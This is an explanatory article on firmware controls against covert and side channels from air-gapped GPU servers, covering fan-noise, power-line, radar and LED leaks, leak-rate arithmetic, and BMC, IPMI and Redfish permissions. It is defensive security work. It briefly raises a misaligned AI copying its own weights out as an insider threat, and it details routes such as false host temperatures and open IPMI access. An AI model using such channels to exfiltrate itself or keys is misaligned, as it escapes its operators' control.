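# Firmware controls that smooth or randomize fan, clock and power behavior

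## What do these firmware controls do, and what leaks are they meant to stop?

Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware beneath the operating system. In a server, it sets fan speeds, chip clock frequencies, the power each processor may draw and the behavior of the status lights. Operators adjust these settings mostly to manage cooling, noise and electricity costs, but the settings also affect security. A program inside the machine can change most of these quantities, and someone outside can hear, see or measure all of them, so the program can transmit data by changing them in a pattern.

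This mainly concerns computers behind an air gap, meaning they are separated from all outside networks. An attacker can't send stolen data out over a network from such a machine and needs another channel. Armed forces, banks and operators of critical infrastructure keep air-gapped machines, and AI companies may soon do so on a large scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for building and running the most valuable models. It is a preliminary draft that draws on security staff from the leading laboratories.

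### Sender and receiver

The attack needs malware already running on the isolated machine and a receiver close enough to pick up the malware's effects on the hardware. Malware has reached isolated networks before, as the worms Stuxnet and Agent.btz did. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) lists tampered supply chains, malicious insiders, social engineering and infected USB drives as ways in. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's paper on protecting AI models, also counts digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks to plan for. The hostile software might also be the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

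The receiver can be an ordinary device. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) picked up fan noise with a Samsung phone. In their scenario the attacker has infected the phone too, so its owner unknowingly carries the attacker's microphone into the room. The receiver in the 2018 power-line experiment was a clamp on the electrical wiring. A camera can record status lights, and a radar can pick up vibration. Firmware settings affect only the sending side. Banning phones and guarding cables deals with the receiving side, although Guri and colleagues (2016) noted that there is sometimes no space for a zone where phones are banned.

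People often confuse two kinds of leak, covert channels and side channels. In a covert channel, software deliberately sends data through something not meant for communication. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers (the "Orange Book"), defines it as any channel a process can exploit "to transfer information in a manner that violates the system's security policy". A side channel is a physical trace, such as power draw, that reveals what a computer is doing although nobody intends to send anything. A current-draw channel, which is a leak read from the electric current that a machine, rack or building draws, can be either kind.

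The difference between a covert channel and a side channel affects the defense. A covert sender can respond to a countermeasure by slowing down, repeating the message, or switching from the fan to the lights. A side channel doesn't adapt, but it leaks for as long as the machine is working, and a listener can average over weeks of the signal. The terms are used loosely, though. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the ways a country might smuggle data past the monitors of an AI treaty, and calls all of them side channels even though the cheater sends the data on purpose.

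### From workload to wall socket

A GPU server is built around the graphics processors that train and run AI models. When a GPU starts a heavy calculation, more of its transistors switch and it draws more current. A small controller on the chip, running its own firmware, monitors power and temperature and adjusts the clock and voltage to stay within limits. Engineers call this dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). A voltage regulator beside the chip delivers the low voltage that the controller requests. The regulator draws current from the server's power supply, which converts alternating current from the wall to direct current.

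Extra work on the chip draws extra current through the power cable. Capacitors along the way absorb the fastest changes in current, but slower ones get through, and the ordinary filter in a power supply does little to block them. US emission rules for such equipment start at 150 or 450 kilohertz, depending on the rule. The signal Guri and colleagues sent in their power-line experiment stayed below 24 kilohertz, so a computer that complies with the rules could still send it.

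Heat takes a different path, through temperature sensors that report to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the BMC as a processor that works independently of the operating system and that administrators reach over a separate management network. It collects temperature, power draw and fan speed, and it can change startup settings and install firmware. On a typical server it also applies the fan curve, the rule that sets fan speed from temperature, and controls some of the lights. Changing a setting through the BMC is called out-of-band control, and changing it from the server's own operating system is called in-band control. Much of what follows depends on which of the two an operator allows, and on nobody breaking into the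 BMC.

Desktop computers have a simpler arrangement, in which a controller on the motherboard raises and lowers the fan speed with temperature. A user can override it from the startup menu or, with the right driver, from the operating system. The fan inside the power supply usually has an internal controller that software cannot reach.

Malware can therefore change a physical quantity by command or through the workload. In command-driven modulation, it orders the change directly, as in the 2016 fan experiment, where software set the fan's speed. In workload-driven modulation, it sends the hardware no command but varies the current the processor draws by computing hard and then idling, as the 2018 power-line malware did. Nothing in the second method looks like an illegitimate request, since programs normally use the processor.

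Software can often change the same quantity either directly, through a control setting, or indirectly, through its workload. A driver can set a fan's speed, but malware can also raise it, more slowly, by running the chip hot enough that the fan curve speeds up the fan. Similarly, any program that reads the disk makes the disk light blink. An operator can block direct control of the fan with little loss by removing permission to set its speed, but can't block the indirect route on a training cluster, because the cluster has to run computations.

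### Four kinds of control

An operator can *fix* a quantity, for instance by locking a fan at one speed or a clock at one frequency. An operator can also *restrict* who may change it, for instance by letting the BMC, but not programs under the operating system, set a power limit. Firmware can *randomize* a quantity by adding variation unrelated to the workload, or *smooth* it. GPU power smoothing, for example, limits how fast a GPU's power rises and falls and keeps it above a set floor. Capacitors or batteries in the rack also absorb swings further along the power path, but they are hardware rather than firmware.

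Restriction limits commands but does not stop workloads from changing fan speed, clock frequency or power draw. Fixing a setting is harder to classify because the effect depends on which setting is fixed. A fan truly locked at one speed responds to neither driver commands nor chip temperature. A chip locked to one frequency still draws more current and power when it is busy than when it is idle.

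A formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, gives a way to compare these controls. It sets the ceiling on what any channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies available to the signal, in hertz; roughly speaking it limits how many separate changes per second can get through. S is the power of the signal at the receiver and N the power of the noise in the same band. S/N, the signal-to-noise ratio, determines how many different levels the receiver can tell apart, and the logarithm turns those levels into bits. (In computer security people also say "bandwidth" when they mean the bit rate, C. The official documents below do.)

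A defender can reduce the bandwidth B, reduce the signal S or raise the noise N. Limiting how fast power may change reduces B by blocking quick changes, and it usually reduces S too by shrinking the swings. Holding a quantity fixed brings S toward zero, and restriction does the same for the part of the signal that depends on commands. Randomizing raises N.

Because of the logarithm, partly suppressing a strong signal does little to slow a leak, and most of the proportional reduction comes only after the signal falls below the noise. *Suppressing Side Channels* gives the example of a power cable whose filter passes 10 kilohertz of bandwidth. When the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the maximum leak rate is about 66,600 bits per second. Cutting the signal by a factor of 100, so that it equals the noise, lowers the maximum to 10,000 bits per second, less than a sevenfold drop. Cutting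 it by another factor of 100 lowers the maximum to about 144 bits per second, a seventyfold drop.

Noise alone never closes a channel, because however large N becomes, C stays above zero as long as some signal remains. The sender can compensate by taking longer over each bit. The added noise also has to be unpredictable. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* cites commodity radios that subtract known noise from what they receive, suppressing it by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000. In that case only the defender knows the noise and can subtract it, but an attacker who could predict a firmware randomizer could do the same.

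This form of the formula assumes that signal and noise are spread evenly across the band. It also assumes perfect coding, so real attacks transmit data well below the rate it gives. Fans are an extreme case because a rotor takes seconds to change speed. The 2016 experiment reached 15 bits per minute at one meter and 10 bits per minute at four and eight meters.

### Keys, source code and weights

Whether 15 bits per minute is a lot depends on what the thief wants. An encryption key of 256 bits takes 256/15 minutes, about 17. One terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is 8 trillion bits. Even at 1,000 bits per second, the fastest rate in the 2018 power-line experiment, that takes 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. The same division for a few other cases, assuming no errors and no compression:

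| Rate | 256-bit key | 1 MB of source code | 70 GB of weights | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits per minute (fan noise, 2016) | 17 minutes | 1 year | 71,000 years | 1 million years |
| 10 bits per second (building's electrical panel, 2018) | 26 seconds | 9 days | 1,800 years | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second (computer's own power line, 2018) | 0.3 seconds | 2.2 hours | 18 years | 250 years |

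Slow channels can realistically leak keys and passwords. They are too slow to leak the model's weights, even with clever compression. Source code is too large to leak through a fan, but a tapped power cable could quite feasibly carry it. Some secrets are shorter than a key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a design for monitoring the data links of AI clusters, identifies the remaining danger of very slow channels as hidden computation whose results someone then signals out in a few bits.

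An encryption key may be as valuable to a thief as the weights. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between the most protected enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, so a thief who has copied one of those drives needs only the key to read it.

An attacker could try to move more data by running many channels at once. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, the US government handbook known as the "Light Pink Book", recommends adding up the rates of parallel channels. On that basis, a thousand servers each sending 1,000 bits per second would move a terabyte in about three months. But the attacker would have to tap a thousand separate cables, and that much equipment would be hard to hide in a guarded hall. Tapping one shared cable is easier but much slower. With only one computer sending, Guri and colleagues saw the rate fall from 1,000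 bits per second to 10 when they moved their clamp from the computer's power line to the building's electrical panel.

Planted hardware is the more serious exception. For a block of eight GPU racks with 64 power cables, filtered as in the example above, *Suppressing Side Channels* puts the theoretical ceiling on the leak rate at 640,000 to 4.3 million bits per second. At the lower rate, a 70-gigabyte model would take about ten days to leak. Reaching these rates requires someone to hide purpose-built transmitters in the servers. Because such transmitters can bypass the fan controller and the GPU's power firmware, the relevant defenses are filters and physical inspection rather than firmware settings.

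### How fast a leak do official documents tolerate?

The Orange Book called any rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals at the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a commonly used device could print them. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* accepts less than 1 bit per second in most settings and recommends that systems be able to log the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. Both documents concern programs signaling to one another inside a shared computer, so their limits apply to fans and power cables only by analogy. The fan channel of 2016 runs at a quarter of a bit per second, which would be acceptable in most settings under the guideline but is fast enough to leak a key in 17 minutes.

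Gligor recognized this problem in a 1993 handbook, which repeats the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second but states that no specific policy justifies them. The right limit depends on the secret. A system that processes 10,000 satellite images could tolerate a leak of 10,000 bits per second, because a spy would get only about 18 images an hour and would probably show up in the logs. A system that issues 64-bit keys for eight-hour sessions could not tolerate even 0.1 bit per second, because a key would leak in under 11 minutes. For that system, Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the session ends before the whole key leaks.

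Later US guidance lets organizations set their own limit on covert-channel bandwidth. In its general catalog of security controls, NIST asks them to reduce that bandwidth to "organization-defined values", as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*. NIST also notes, in text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, that eliminating covert channels completely is usually impossible without a significant loss of performance.

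The 2026 documents on AI data centers have not filled the gap. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap how fast data can leave the enclaves that hold model weights, with the cap set low enough for the model's size that theft would take impractically long, but they list the actual thresholds as an open question. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways for some high-security sites but give no rate. Both ideas apply to network links, so they would not limit a signal carried by fan noise or supply current. For physical leaks, the SL5 draft relies mainly on the building: no cameras, microphones or wireless devices in the protected zones, radio shielding, and power conditioning to defeat power-line analysis.

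*Suppressing Side Channels* argues for tolerating leaks of single-digit kilobits per second, because a model with 70 billion parameters (the 70-gigabyte case in the table) would take more than three years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. That rate is 2.5 million times Gligor's limit for session keys. The two limits don't contradict each other, because one is meant to protect weights and the other keys, but an operator who adopts the higher limit leaves room for a 256-bit key to leak in a twentieth of a second.

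How much a firmware control must accomplish also depends on the secret. Weights are safe from the fan channel even without a control. A moderate reduction does little by itself to protect a key, because slowing the fan channel tenfold only lengthens the time needed to leak it from 17 minutes to just under three hours, which helps only if the key has expired by then. Keeping the key away from the malware may help more. The SL5 draft calls for a secure element in each AI chip that stores keys where the host computer cannot read them, so malware confined to the host would have no key to send.

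## Does locking the fan speed stop data leaking through fan noise?

Locking the fan speed stops the leak if the speed stays constant. Locking only the fan curve is weaker, because malware can still change the fan's speed by heating the chip. How much this matters depends on how quickly malware can send data by heating the chip compared with controlling the fan directly.

### How speed becomes sound

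As each blade passes a fixed part of the fan's housing it pushes a pulse of air, and the pulses together make a tone. Engineers call its pitch the blade pass frequency:

f = n × R / 60

Here n is the number of blades, R is the speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and f is the frequency in hertz. A seven-blade fan turning at 1,000 rpm produces a tone of 7 × 1,000 / 60 ≈ 117 hertz. At 4,000 rpm the tone is 467 hertz, slightly above the note orchestras tune to. Going from 4,000 to 4,250 rpm raises it by 29 hertz, a change that a phone's microphone can easily pick up.

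In measurements by Guri and colleagues, the formula was more accurate at high fan speeds than at low ones. At 4,100 and 4,500 rpm, they recorded tones within about two hertz of the predicted ones. At 1,000 and 1,600 rpm, they recorded roughly 145 and 170 hertz, where the formula gives 117 and 187. They suspected that slow fans make a less predictable noise.

Loudness also rises steeply with fan speed. By a common rule of thumb, sound energy grows with the fifth power of the speed, so doubling the speed produces 32 times as much sound energy. Going from 4,000 to 4,250 rpm adds about 35 percent, or 1.3 decibels. A receiver can therefore track either pitch or loudness. Guri and colleagues found that using pitch allowed faster transmission and was less sensitive to background noise, while loudness was more useful when the attacker doesn't know what kind of fan the machine has.

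A slightly unbalanced fan also shakes the surface under the computer once per revolution. In *AiR-ViBeR*, Guri (2020) used the motion sensor of a phone on the same table to detect a 3,000 rpm fan as a 50-hertz vibration. Sound and vibration both depend on the fan speed R, so a control that actually keeps R constant affects both.

### How fast the demonstrations went

In the 2016 Fansmitter experiment, Guri and colleagues had a Dell desktop alternate between two fan speeds, one for 0 and one for 1, in a lab with seven workstations and a running air conditioner. With speeds of 1,000 and 1,600 rpm and a ten-second hold on each bit, they got 3 bits per minute. With 4,000 and 4,250 rpm and no hold, they sent eight bits in 32 seconds, their top rate of 15 bits per minute. The rotor took almost all of the four seconds per bit to change speed.

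Malware can send data faster when the fan changes speed more quickly or by a smaller amount. Guri and colleagues reached 60 bits per minute per fan in the 2020 journal version, at distances of 1 to 8 meters, using processor, graphics-card and case fans. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes. In *GPU-FAN* (2022), malware changed the speed of a graphics card's fans too slightly for users to notice, and a phone or laptop several meters away could recover a small amount of data.

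The fastest fan channel uses radar instead of sound. In *SpiralSpy* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues aimed a small millimeter-wave radar at the fans of 71 devices, including 20 graphics cards, 20 processor coolers and 20 small connected gadgets. The radar cost less than $100 to make. The malware signaled by raising a fan's speed by 1 percent of its maximum, which takes about a third of a second. One fan carried 2 bits per second, and three fans together carried 6. The radar read fan speeds with over 99 percent accuracy from eight meters away, and the attack also worked through a 20-centimeter wall from 70 centimeters away.

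At 6 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes 43 seconds to send, plus about half a minute to mark the start and end of the message. Nobody in the room would hear the transmission. On a cooler with a top speed of 1,200 rpm, a 1 percent change in speed is 12 rpm, which would shift the tone of a seven-blade fan by 1.4 hertz. Background noise, natural or artificial, does not protect against this receiver.

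These fan channels all work by direct command. Malware that cannot set the speed cannot use them. (The vibration experiment is weaker evidence on this point than it looks, because Guri wired the fan's control pin to a separate hobby computer inside the case. It showed that a phone can feel the signal, not that software on the desktop can produce it.)

In 2016, Guri and colleagues listed fan regulation as one defense but warned that low-level malware can bypass it. They meant regulation by a device driver, which runs on the same machine as the malware. A lock inside the BMC is harder to bypass, provided the BMC also refuses fan commands from the operating system. Neither Guri's group nor Li and colleagues measured how well a lock works, so the comparison below is inferred from how fans behave.

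### A locked curve still follows the workload

If the BMC applies a fixed fan curve and ignores every request to change the speed, malware can change the fan speed only by changing the chip's temperature, which is slower. In *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), Islam, Yang and colleagues studied a group of four Dell rack servers under the manufacturer's default fan control. When the servers' power draw jumped from 230 to 845 watts, the fans took about 60 seconds to respond because the temperature had to build up first. According to Li and colleagues, ordinary fan control typically updates the speed only every 5 to 60 seconds and then takes another 10 to 20 seconds to reach the new target. They estimated that an attacker would need about 40 seconds to send each bit and dismissed the method as impractical.

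At 40 seconds per bit, a 256-bit key takes 2.8 hours to send. If each bit needs a minute to heat up and a minute to cool down, the key takes 8.5 hours. Using four fan speeds instead of two could halve these times if the receiver can tell the four apart. These estimates are based on cooling behavior, and errors would slow a real attack somewhat.

Locking the fan curve therefore increases the time needed to leak a key from seconds or minutes to hours. That would probably protect a key that expires within the hour, but not one that stays in use for months.

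The shape of the fan curve also affects how much leaks. The Dell fans reacted to a sudden rise in power by jumping to a very high speed and then settling, apparently to get ahead of the heat. Islam and colleagues repeated the test on Supermicro servers, whose fans sped up moderately at first and went faster only if the load lasted. The Supermicro behavior is better for security because short bursts of work barely change the sound, whereas the Dell overshoot clearly reveals a sudden rise in power to anyone listening.

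Malware could also change the fan speed without heating anything if the fan curve uses a temperature reported by the host, the server's main computer, where the malware runs. OpenBMC is open-source firmware for management controllers (BMCs). According to *Set failsafePwm by pid configuration*, its fan program takes temperatures from sensors the BMC reads itself "as well as host-provided information". If the curve uses that information, malware could report a false temperature, and its signaling speed would be limited by the fan and its control loop, which respond in seconds. Locking the curve prevents this only if the curve depends solely on sensors the host cannot write to.

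### Fewer speeds, slower changes and random offsets

An operator can slow the temperature route further by giving the curve only a few steps. OpenBMC supports a "stepwise" controller type as well as continuous ones. If a BMC allows two speeds and chooses between them once every ten minutes, the fan carries at most one bit per ten minutes, and a 256-bit key takes about 43 hours to leak. With five speeds, each choice carries up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the key takes about 18 hours. Doubling the interval halves the maximum leak rate, while cutting the number of speeds reduces it only logarithmically.

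Delaying the fan's response by a fixed time doesn't reduce the leak. If the fan always responds ten minutes late, the message arrives ten minutes late at the same rate. To slow the leak, the firmware has to limit how often the fan speed can change.

A chip at full load can't go ten minutes without more airflow, so firmware can safely delay only the fan's slowdowns. The malware therefore controls when the fan speeds up, and it can encode data in that timing. If it picks one of eight possible minutes for each speedup and a listener can tell which one, a cycle of about 13.5 minutes carries three bits. Sending the key then takes 19 hours instead of 43.

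Adding a random offset to the fan speed works less well than locking it. The BMC could only add speed, since less air than the fan curve calls for might overheat the chip. An offset of up to 5 percent would hide a single 1 percent step like those Li and colleagues used, but a sender that changes fan speed through temperature can produce much larger swings. Islam and colleagues reason that fan speed is roughly proportional to server power, so a server going from half power to full power would about double its fan speed. Hiding that change would take random offsets large enough to nearly double the fan speed. The fans would then spend much of their time near full speed, and a sender could still get data out by repeating its signal. Holding the fans at the top of that range would leak less and use only somewhat more power.

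The table assumes that the BMC enforces each setting and that the host can neither send fan commands nor supply temperatures.

| Setting | What still moves the fan | Estimated time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| No lock, for comparison | Commands and temperature | 43 seconds (three fans, radar) to 17 minutes (one fan, phone, 2016) |
| Locked curve | Temperature | About 3 to 9 hours |
| Locked curve with a small random offset | Temperature, plus noise | Somewhat longer than without the offset |
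| Two speeds, ten-minute hold | Temperature, in rare steps | About 19 to 43 hours |
| One fixed speed | Only the safety override | No leak through fan speed in normal running |

### Does a fixed speed also defeat the radar?

In principle, a fixed fan speed defeats every receiver that reads rotation. The radar, the microphone and the motion sensor all measure fan speed, so if the speed carries no message, a better instrument doesn't help. Islam and colleagues note that, for sound, running the fans at maximum speed all the time destroys the link between noise and power. They rejected this for shared data centers because it wastes a great deal of energy and because the operator doesn't control the tenants' servers. Only the energy objection applies to a company that owns its training cluster.

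A fan set to a fixed speed still varies a little. Li and colleagues put the error in mechanical speed control at around 10 percent, and their radar can distinguish settings that differ by 1 percent. If the variation followed the workload, for example because a busy processor lowered the fan's supply voltage, the fan would still leak a faint signal. Their results suggest that any such effect is small. They ran processors and graphics cards at loads from 20 to 100 percent, and the radar still identified the commanded speed more than 99 percent of the time, which would be hard if the load itself changed the fan speed by 1 percent. A smaller effect might still show up in measurements averaged over days. An operator can reduce it by having the BMC hold the measured speed constant rather than the drive signal it sends to the fan.

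Li and colleagues objected to locking the fans because they expected irritating noise and higher power use, and because some professional software relies on fine control of the fans. The noise and software objections apply more to offices than to server halls, where people rarely sit next to the machines and training software doesn't need to set fan speeds.

Fixing the fan speed shifts some of the information from fan noise to the temperature of the air leaving the server. With constant airflow, that air gets warmer as the server's power rises, whereas a fan that speeds up with the load keeps the air temperature steadier. Islam and colleagues describe earlier work in which one tenant of a data center estimated its neighbors' power from warm air drifting to its own sensors. This path is slower than sound and easier to block. The heat took around 100 seconds to arrive, and the enclosures that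 many data centers now use to separate hot air from cold reduce or remove the effect.

### The safety override

Operators can't always keep a fan from speeding up. If a neighboring fan fails or the room gets hot, the server must get more air or shut down, so fan firmware includes an emergency mode. In OpenBMC, the operator defines a "failsafe" speed for each cooling zone. According to OpenBMC's *How to Configure Phosphor-pid-control*, fans in emergency mode normally run at the failsafe speed or the calculated speed, whichever is higher. Another option applies the failsafe speed when the fan-control program shuts down in an orderly way, but not when it crashes. OpenBMC developers tested this option by stopping the program and watching the fans speed up.

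Failsafe mode has triggers other than overheating. A log in Google's *PID*, a change to the same program, shows a server in failsafe mode because the temperature sensors on its memory modules were returning invalid readings. Malware that can make a reading invalid could therefore signal by switching the fans between their normal speed and the failsafe speed, even on a server whose normal speed never varies.

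Setting the fixed speed high enough largely closes this gap. If it is at least as high as the failsafe speed, a bad sensor reading makes no audible difference, because the fan runs at whichever speed is higher. The fixed speed must also be enough to cool the chips under the heaviest load they can sustain, or malware could cause real overheating by working them hard.

OpenBMC lets the operator set a minimum output for each zone, which commonly serves as the lowest fan speed. If this minimum is high enough for full load, the fans run at a fixed speed in ordinary operation, and the controller can still raise it in an emergency. Malware could try to signal by triggering emergencies, but if the fans then stayed fast until a technician reset them, each use would leak a few bits at most and bring a person to the machine. A stricter alternative is OpenBMC's build option that holds fans at exactly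 the failsafe speed even when the calculated speed is higher, but this reduces cooling when the server may need it.

### From a desktop to a server hall

The covert-channel demonstrations mostly used desktop parts and small devices in quiet rooms. The best evidence on server halls concerns a side channel. Islam and colleagues considered a malicious tenant in a shared data center who listens to other tenants' fans to learn when those tenants are drawing the most power, and then overloads the shared supply at those times. They tested this in a university data center with 14 racks.

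At first, the air conditioning was so loud that a rack of 20 servers sounded almost the same at 4 kilowatts as at 2.8. But an air conditioner's big, slow blowers are lower-pitched than server fans, and once the researchers removed sound below 200 hertz, the remaining sound energy was 1.7 times as high at 4 kilowatts as at 2.8. With four microphones on the attacker's rack, they detected 54 percent of the moments when an overload was possible, and 48 percent of the attacks they launched succeeded. Two of the three neighbors in that test were loudspeakers playing recorded server noise. The useful range was a few meters.

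In *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, Karimi and Arab (2020) later applied a neural network to the same group's recordings. They sorted 20-second clips into four levels of server power and got 97 percent right in the quiet lab and 85 percent with the air conditioning running. Those scores are probably too high, because they split the clips at random into training and test sets, so many test clips came from seconds before or after a training clip. Still, both studies show that ordinary room noise doesn't hide what a group of servers is doing from a nearby microphone.

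A single server's fan noise is easier to hide. In the university test, all 20 servers changed their power together, and the total sound energy above 200 hertz rose by about 70 percent. If only one server had changed, the rise would have been about 3.5 percent, assuming the microphone was equally far from each. The pitch is also harder to follow, because each Dell server had seven fans running at different speeds, with no single dominant tone. A large hall therefore gives decent protection against one infected server, but much less against malware inside a training job, which could make whole racks heat up and cool down together.

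Noise in the hall doesn't interfere with a radar, but the number of fans might. Li and colleagues read at most three fans at once, and 20 servers like the Dells contain 140. A radar would also have to be inside the room or behind an unshielded wall, and the radio shielding in the SL5 draft would prevent it from working through the wall. The graphics-card attack is the least applicable to data centers, because their GPUs usually have no fans of their own and depend on the server's. Liquid cooling reduces the number of fans further.

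Nobody seems to have published a test of covertly sending data through fan noise in a working hall of GPU servers. A firmware setting can remove most of the fan signal at its source, so the survey *SoK Acoustic Side Channels* is too pessimistic about fans when it says that soundproofing is expensive, masking noise is often impractical, and "you cannot just patch this with an update". But locking the fan speed doesn't stop leaks through other channels. *MagWhisper*, a 2026 paper on air-gapped GPU machines, treats fan noise as an earlier method and reports sending data through a wall by magnetic field instead.

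## Can software be denied control of fans, LEDs and power limits?

An operator can deny ordinary programs these controls, and the default permissions on NVIDIA's GPUs already block most of this access. Malware with administrator rights is harder to block, because the GPU driver normally accepts any request from an administrator. Permissions also can't stop a program from changing the power draw by doing more or less work.

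### Four ways in

The operating system's drivers control the drives, network cards and parts of the motherboard. On Linux, changing hardware settings through a driver normally requires root, the administrator account.

GPU makers add their own tools, such as NVIDIA's command-line program nvidia-smi and its library NVML, which any program can call. According to NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, the NVML functions that change a GPU's state need root or administrator access, and other users get an error. AMD also requires root to change a fan's speed, according to its *Physical State Control*.

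The server's operating system can also send commands to the BMC over a connection inside the machine, using an older standard called IPMI. Administrators use a newer web-based standard called Redfish over the management network.

| Route | Who can use it by default | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system drivers | Root | Running jobs without root |
| nvidia-smi and NVML | Root, with a few exceptions | Running jobs without root and leaving the default permissions alone |
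| IPMI from the host | Root on the server, with no BMC password | A BMC policy that blocks or filters commands from the host |
| Redfish | Anyone with a suitable BMC account | A management network that jobs can't reach, and read-only accounts |

Blocking the BMC routes does not affect the GPU tools, which access the GPU through its driver, so an operator has to lock down both.

### The GPU's own tools

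NVIDIA's management tools give software more control over clocks and power than over fans. NVML can set fan speed only on cards with their own fans, which most data-center GPUs lack. But according to NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual, root can lock a GPU's clock frequency, set its power limit within a fixed range, and on some models choose the temperature the GPU tries to hold under load.

Ordinary users can sometimes get around the root requirement. On older GPUs, they could turn automatic clock boosting on and off unless root had forbidden it. From the Pascal generation of 2016 onward, a different setting controls boosting. Root can also open certain restricted functions to everyone, perhaps so that researchers can tune their own jobs. That permission lasts until the driver reloads, so an operator can clear it with a restart.

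More recently, users without root access have gained a way to change a GPU's power behavior through the job scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs come with "power profiles", ready-made combinations of clock, power and memory settings for particular kinds of work. Setting one through nvidia-smi takes root, but NVIDIA expects most users to request one when they submit a job to the scheduler, which has the privileges to apply it, according to *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles*.

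Letting jobs choose a power profile leaks very little. NVIDIA describes two goals (saving energy or maximizing speed) and three kinds of job, which makes six combinations. If the scheduler offered all six, each choice would carry log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and a 256-bit key would take about 100 jobs. An operator can prevent even this leak by fixing one profile for each group of servers.

Locked GPU clocks also return to their defaults whenever the server reboots or the driver reloads, so the operator has to reapply the lock each time and check that it took effect.

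The bigger problem is that malware with root access can undo any lock that root can set. NVIDIA has made at least one exception, the EDPp multiplier, which neither NVML nor nvidia-smi can change. It governs brief peaks, around 50 milliseconds long, when a GPU draws more than its rated power. NVIDIA could presumably protect the power limit and the clock lock the same way, which would be more useful for an air-gapped cluster than any permission inside the operating system.

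### Commands from the host to the BMC

The local IPMI connection is a serious weakness because it requires no login. OpenBMC runs commands from such connections with administrator privilege, according to *LightsOut* (2026), the slides for a security talk. A BMC administrator can configure everything, including the network and other users' accounts, according to OpenBMC's *user management*. On a server left in this state, malware that gains root on the host is effectively a BMC administrator too. If the server's maker provides an IPMI command for fan speed, the malware can use it even if the BMC has a fan lock.

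Intel's *What is the Meaning of the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Policy Message* explains three policies that Intel offered for this connection on its own servers. (KCS is the usual form of the local connection.) "Allow All" accepts every command and is intended for setting up a new server. "Restricted" accepts only a limited set. "Deny All" blocks all IPMI commands over the connection. If nobody changes the policy after setup, the server goes into service with the connection open.

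Intel warns that "Restricted" and "Deny All" both depart from the IPMI standard and can disrupt management software running on the host. This disruption seems minor for an isolated training server, since the operator can collect the same readings over the management network, which the policy doesn't affect. Intel has discontinued these servers, and other makers use different names and defaults for such settings, so a buyer would need to ask whether they offer an equivalent of "Deny All".

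OpenBMC has similar controls. *IPMI Whitelisted commands for FRU and OEM repositories* (Joseph, 2017) describes a restricted mode in which the BMC runs only commands on an approved list. How much this helps depends on the list. If it omits fan commands but lets the host report temperatures, malware could still change fan speed by feeding the fan curve a false reading, as described earlier.

Intel's version for OpenBMC also checks whether the server has finished starting up. In Mauery's test, reported in *Create an OEM Intel IPMI whitelist filter*, the BMC accepted a command from the host before the startup checks were complete and denied one afterward. This is a sensible compromise because the startup firmware has legitimate reasons to talk to the BMC, but every reboot briefly reopens the connection. The operator then depends on malware being unable to alter the software that runs during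 startup.

Another OpenBMC change, *ipmi-whitelist:Allow set securitymode cmd from KCS*, lets the host send the command that sets the restriction mode. The filter had been blocking the host from switching to a mode called "Provisioned Host Disabled", which the developers wanted to allow. The change is harmless if the host can only tighten the restriction, but root malware can remove the filter if the command can also loosen it. An operator should test the command before relying on the filter.

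### Redfish and its accounts

Redfish authenticates its users, as do IPMI over the network and remote login, according to OpenBMC's *Network Security Considerations*. The account's role then determines what the user may change. OpenBMC's *redfish authorization* lists the roles as Administrator, Operator, ReadOnly and NoAccess. An Operator can't manage other users but can configure components, which may well include fans and power limits. The firmware's source code fixes what each role may do, so a cluster's owner can't restrict the Operator role through a setting. Software that only collects temperatures and power readings should therefore have a ReadOnly account.

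Accounts that can write power settings need much more protection. NVIDIA's power-management service for DGX servers uses Redfish to set power limits for whole nodes and for individual GPUs, CPUs and memory, according to the *Redfish API*. Malware that stole the service's password could lower and raise the power of many servers together, producing a far larger signal than one infected machine could. The password shouldn't be on any server that runs training jobs, and those servers shouldn't be able to reach the management network.

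Closing Redfish altogether would be a mistake. Operators need a way to change and verify settings without interference from malware on the host, and Redfish's out-of-band control provides one.

### Which lights can firmware freeze?

A light-emitting diode (LED) can switch on and off far faster than a fan can change speed. Guri's group signaled through a hard drive's activity light in *LED-it-GO* (2017) and through a network card's lights in *ETHERLED* (2022). The receiver often limits the data rate. A camera recording 60 frames per second can capture at most 60 on-or-off states per second from one light, enough to receive a 256-bit key in a little over four seconds. A light sensor can follow faster blinking, but both receivers need a view of the light, directly or by reflection.

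How well firmware can control a light depends on what switches it. Most servers have an identification light that a technician turns on remotely to find the right machine in a rack. The BMC controls this light, and normal computing doesn't affect it. Once the operator has blocked IPMI commands from the host and protected the Redfish accounts, malware on the host cannot blink it. The only drawback is some loss of convenience.

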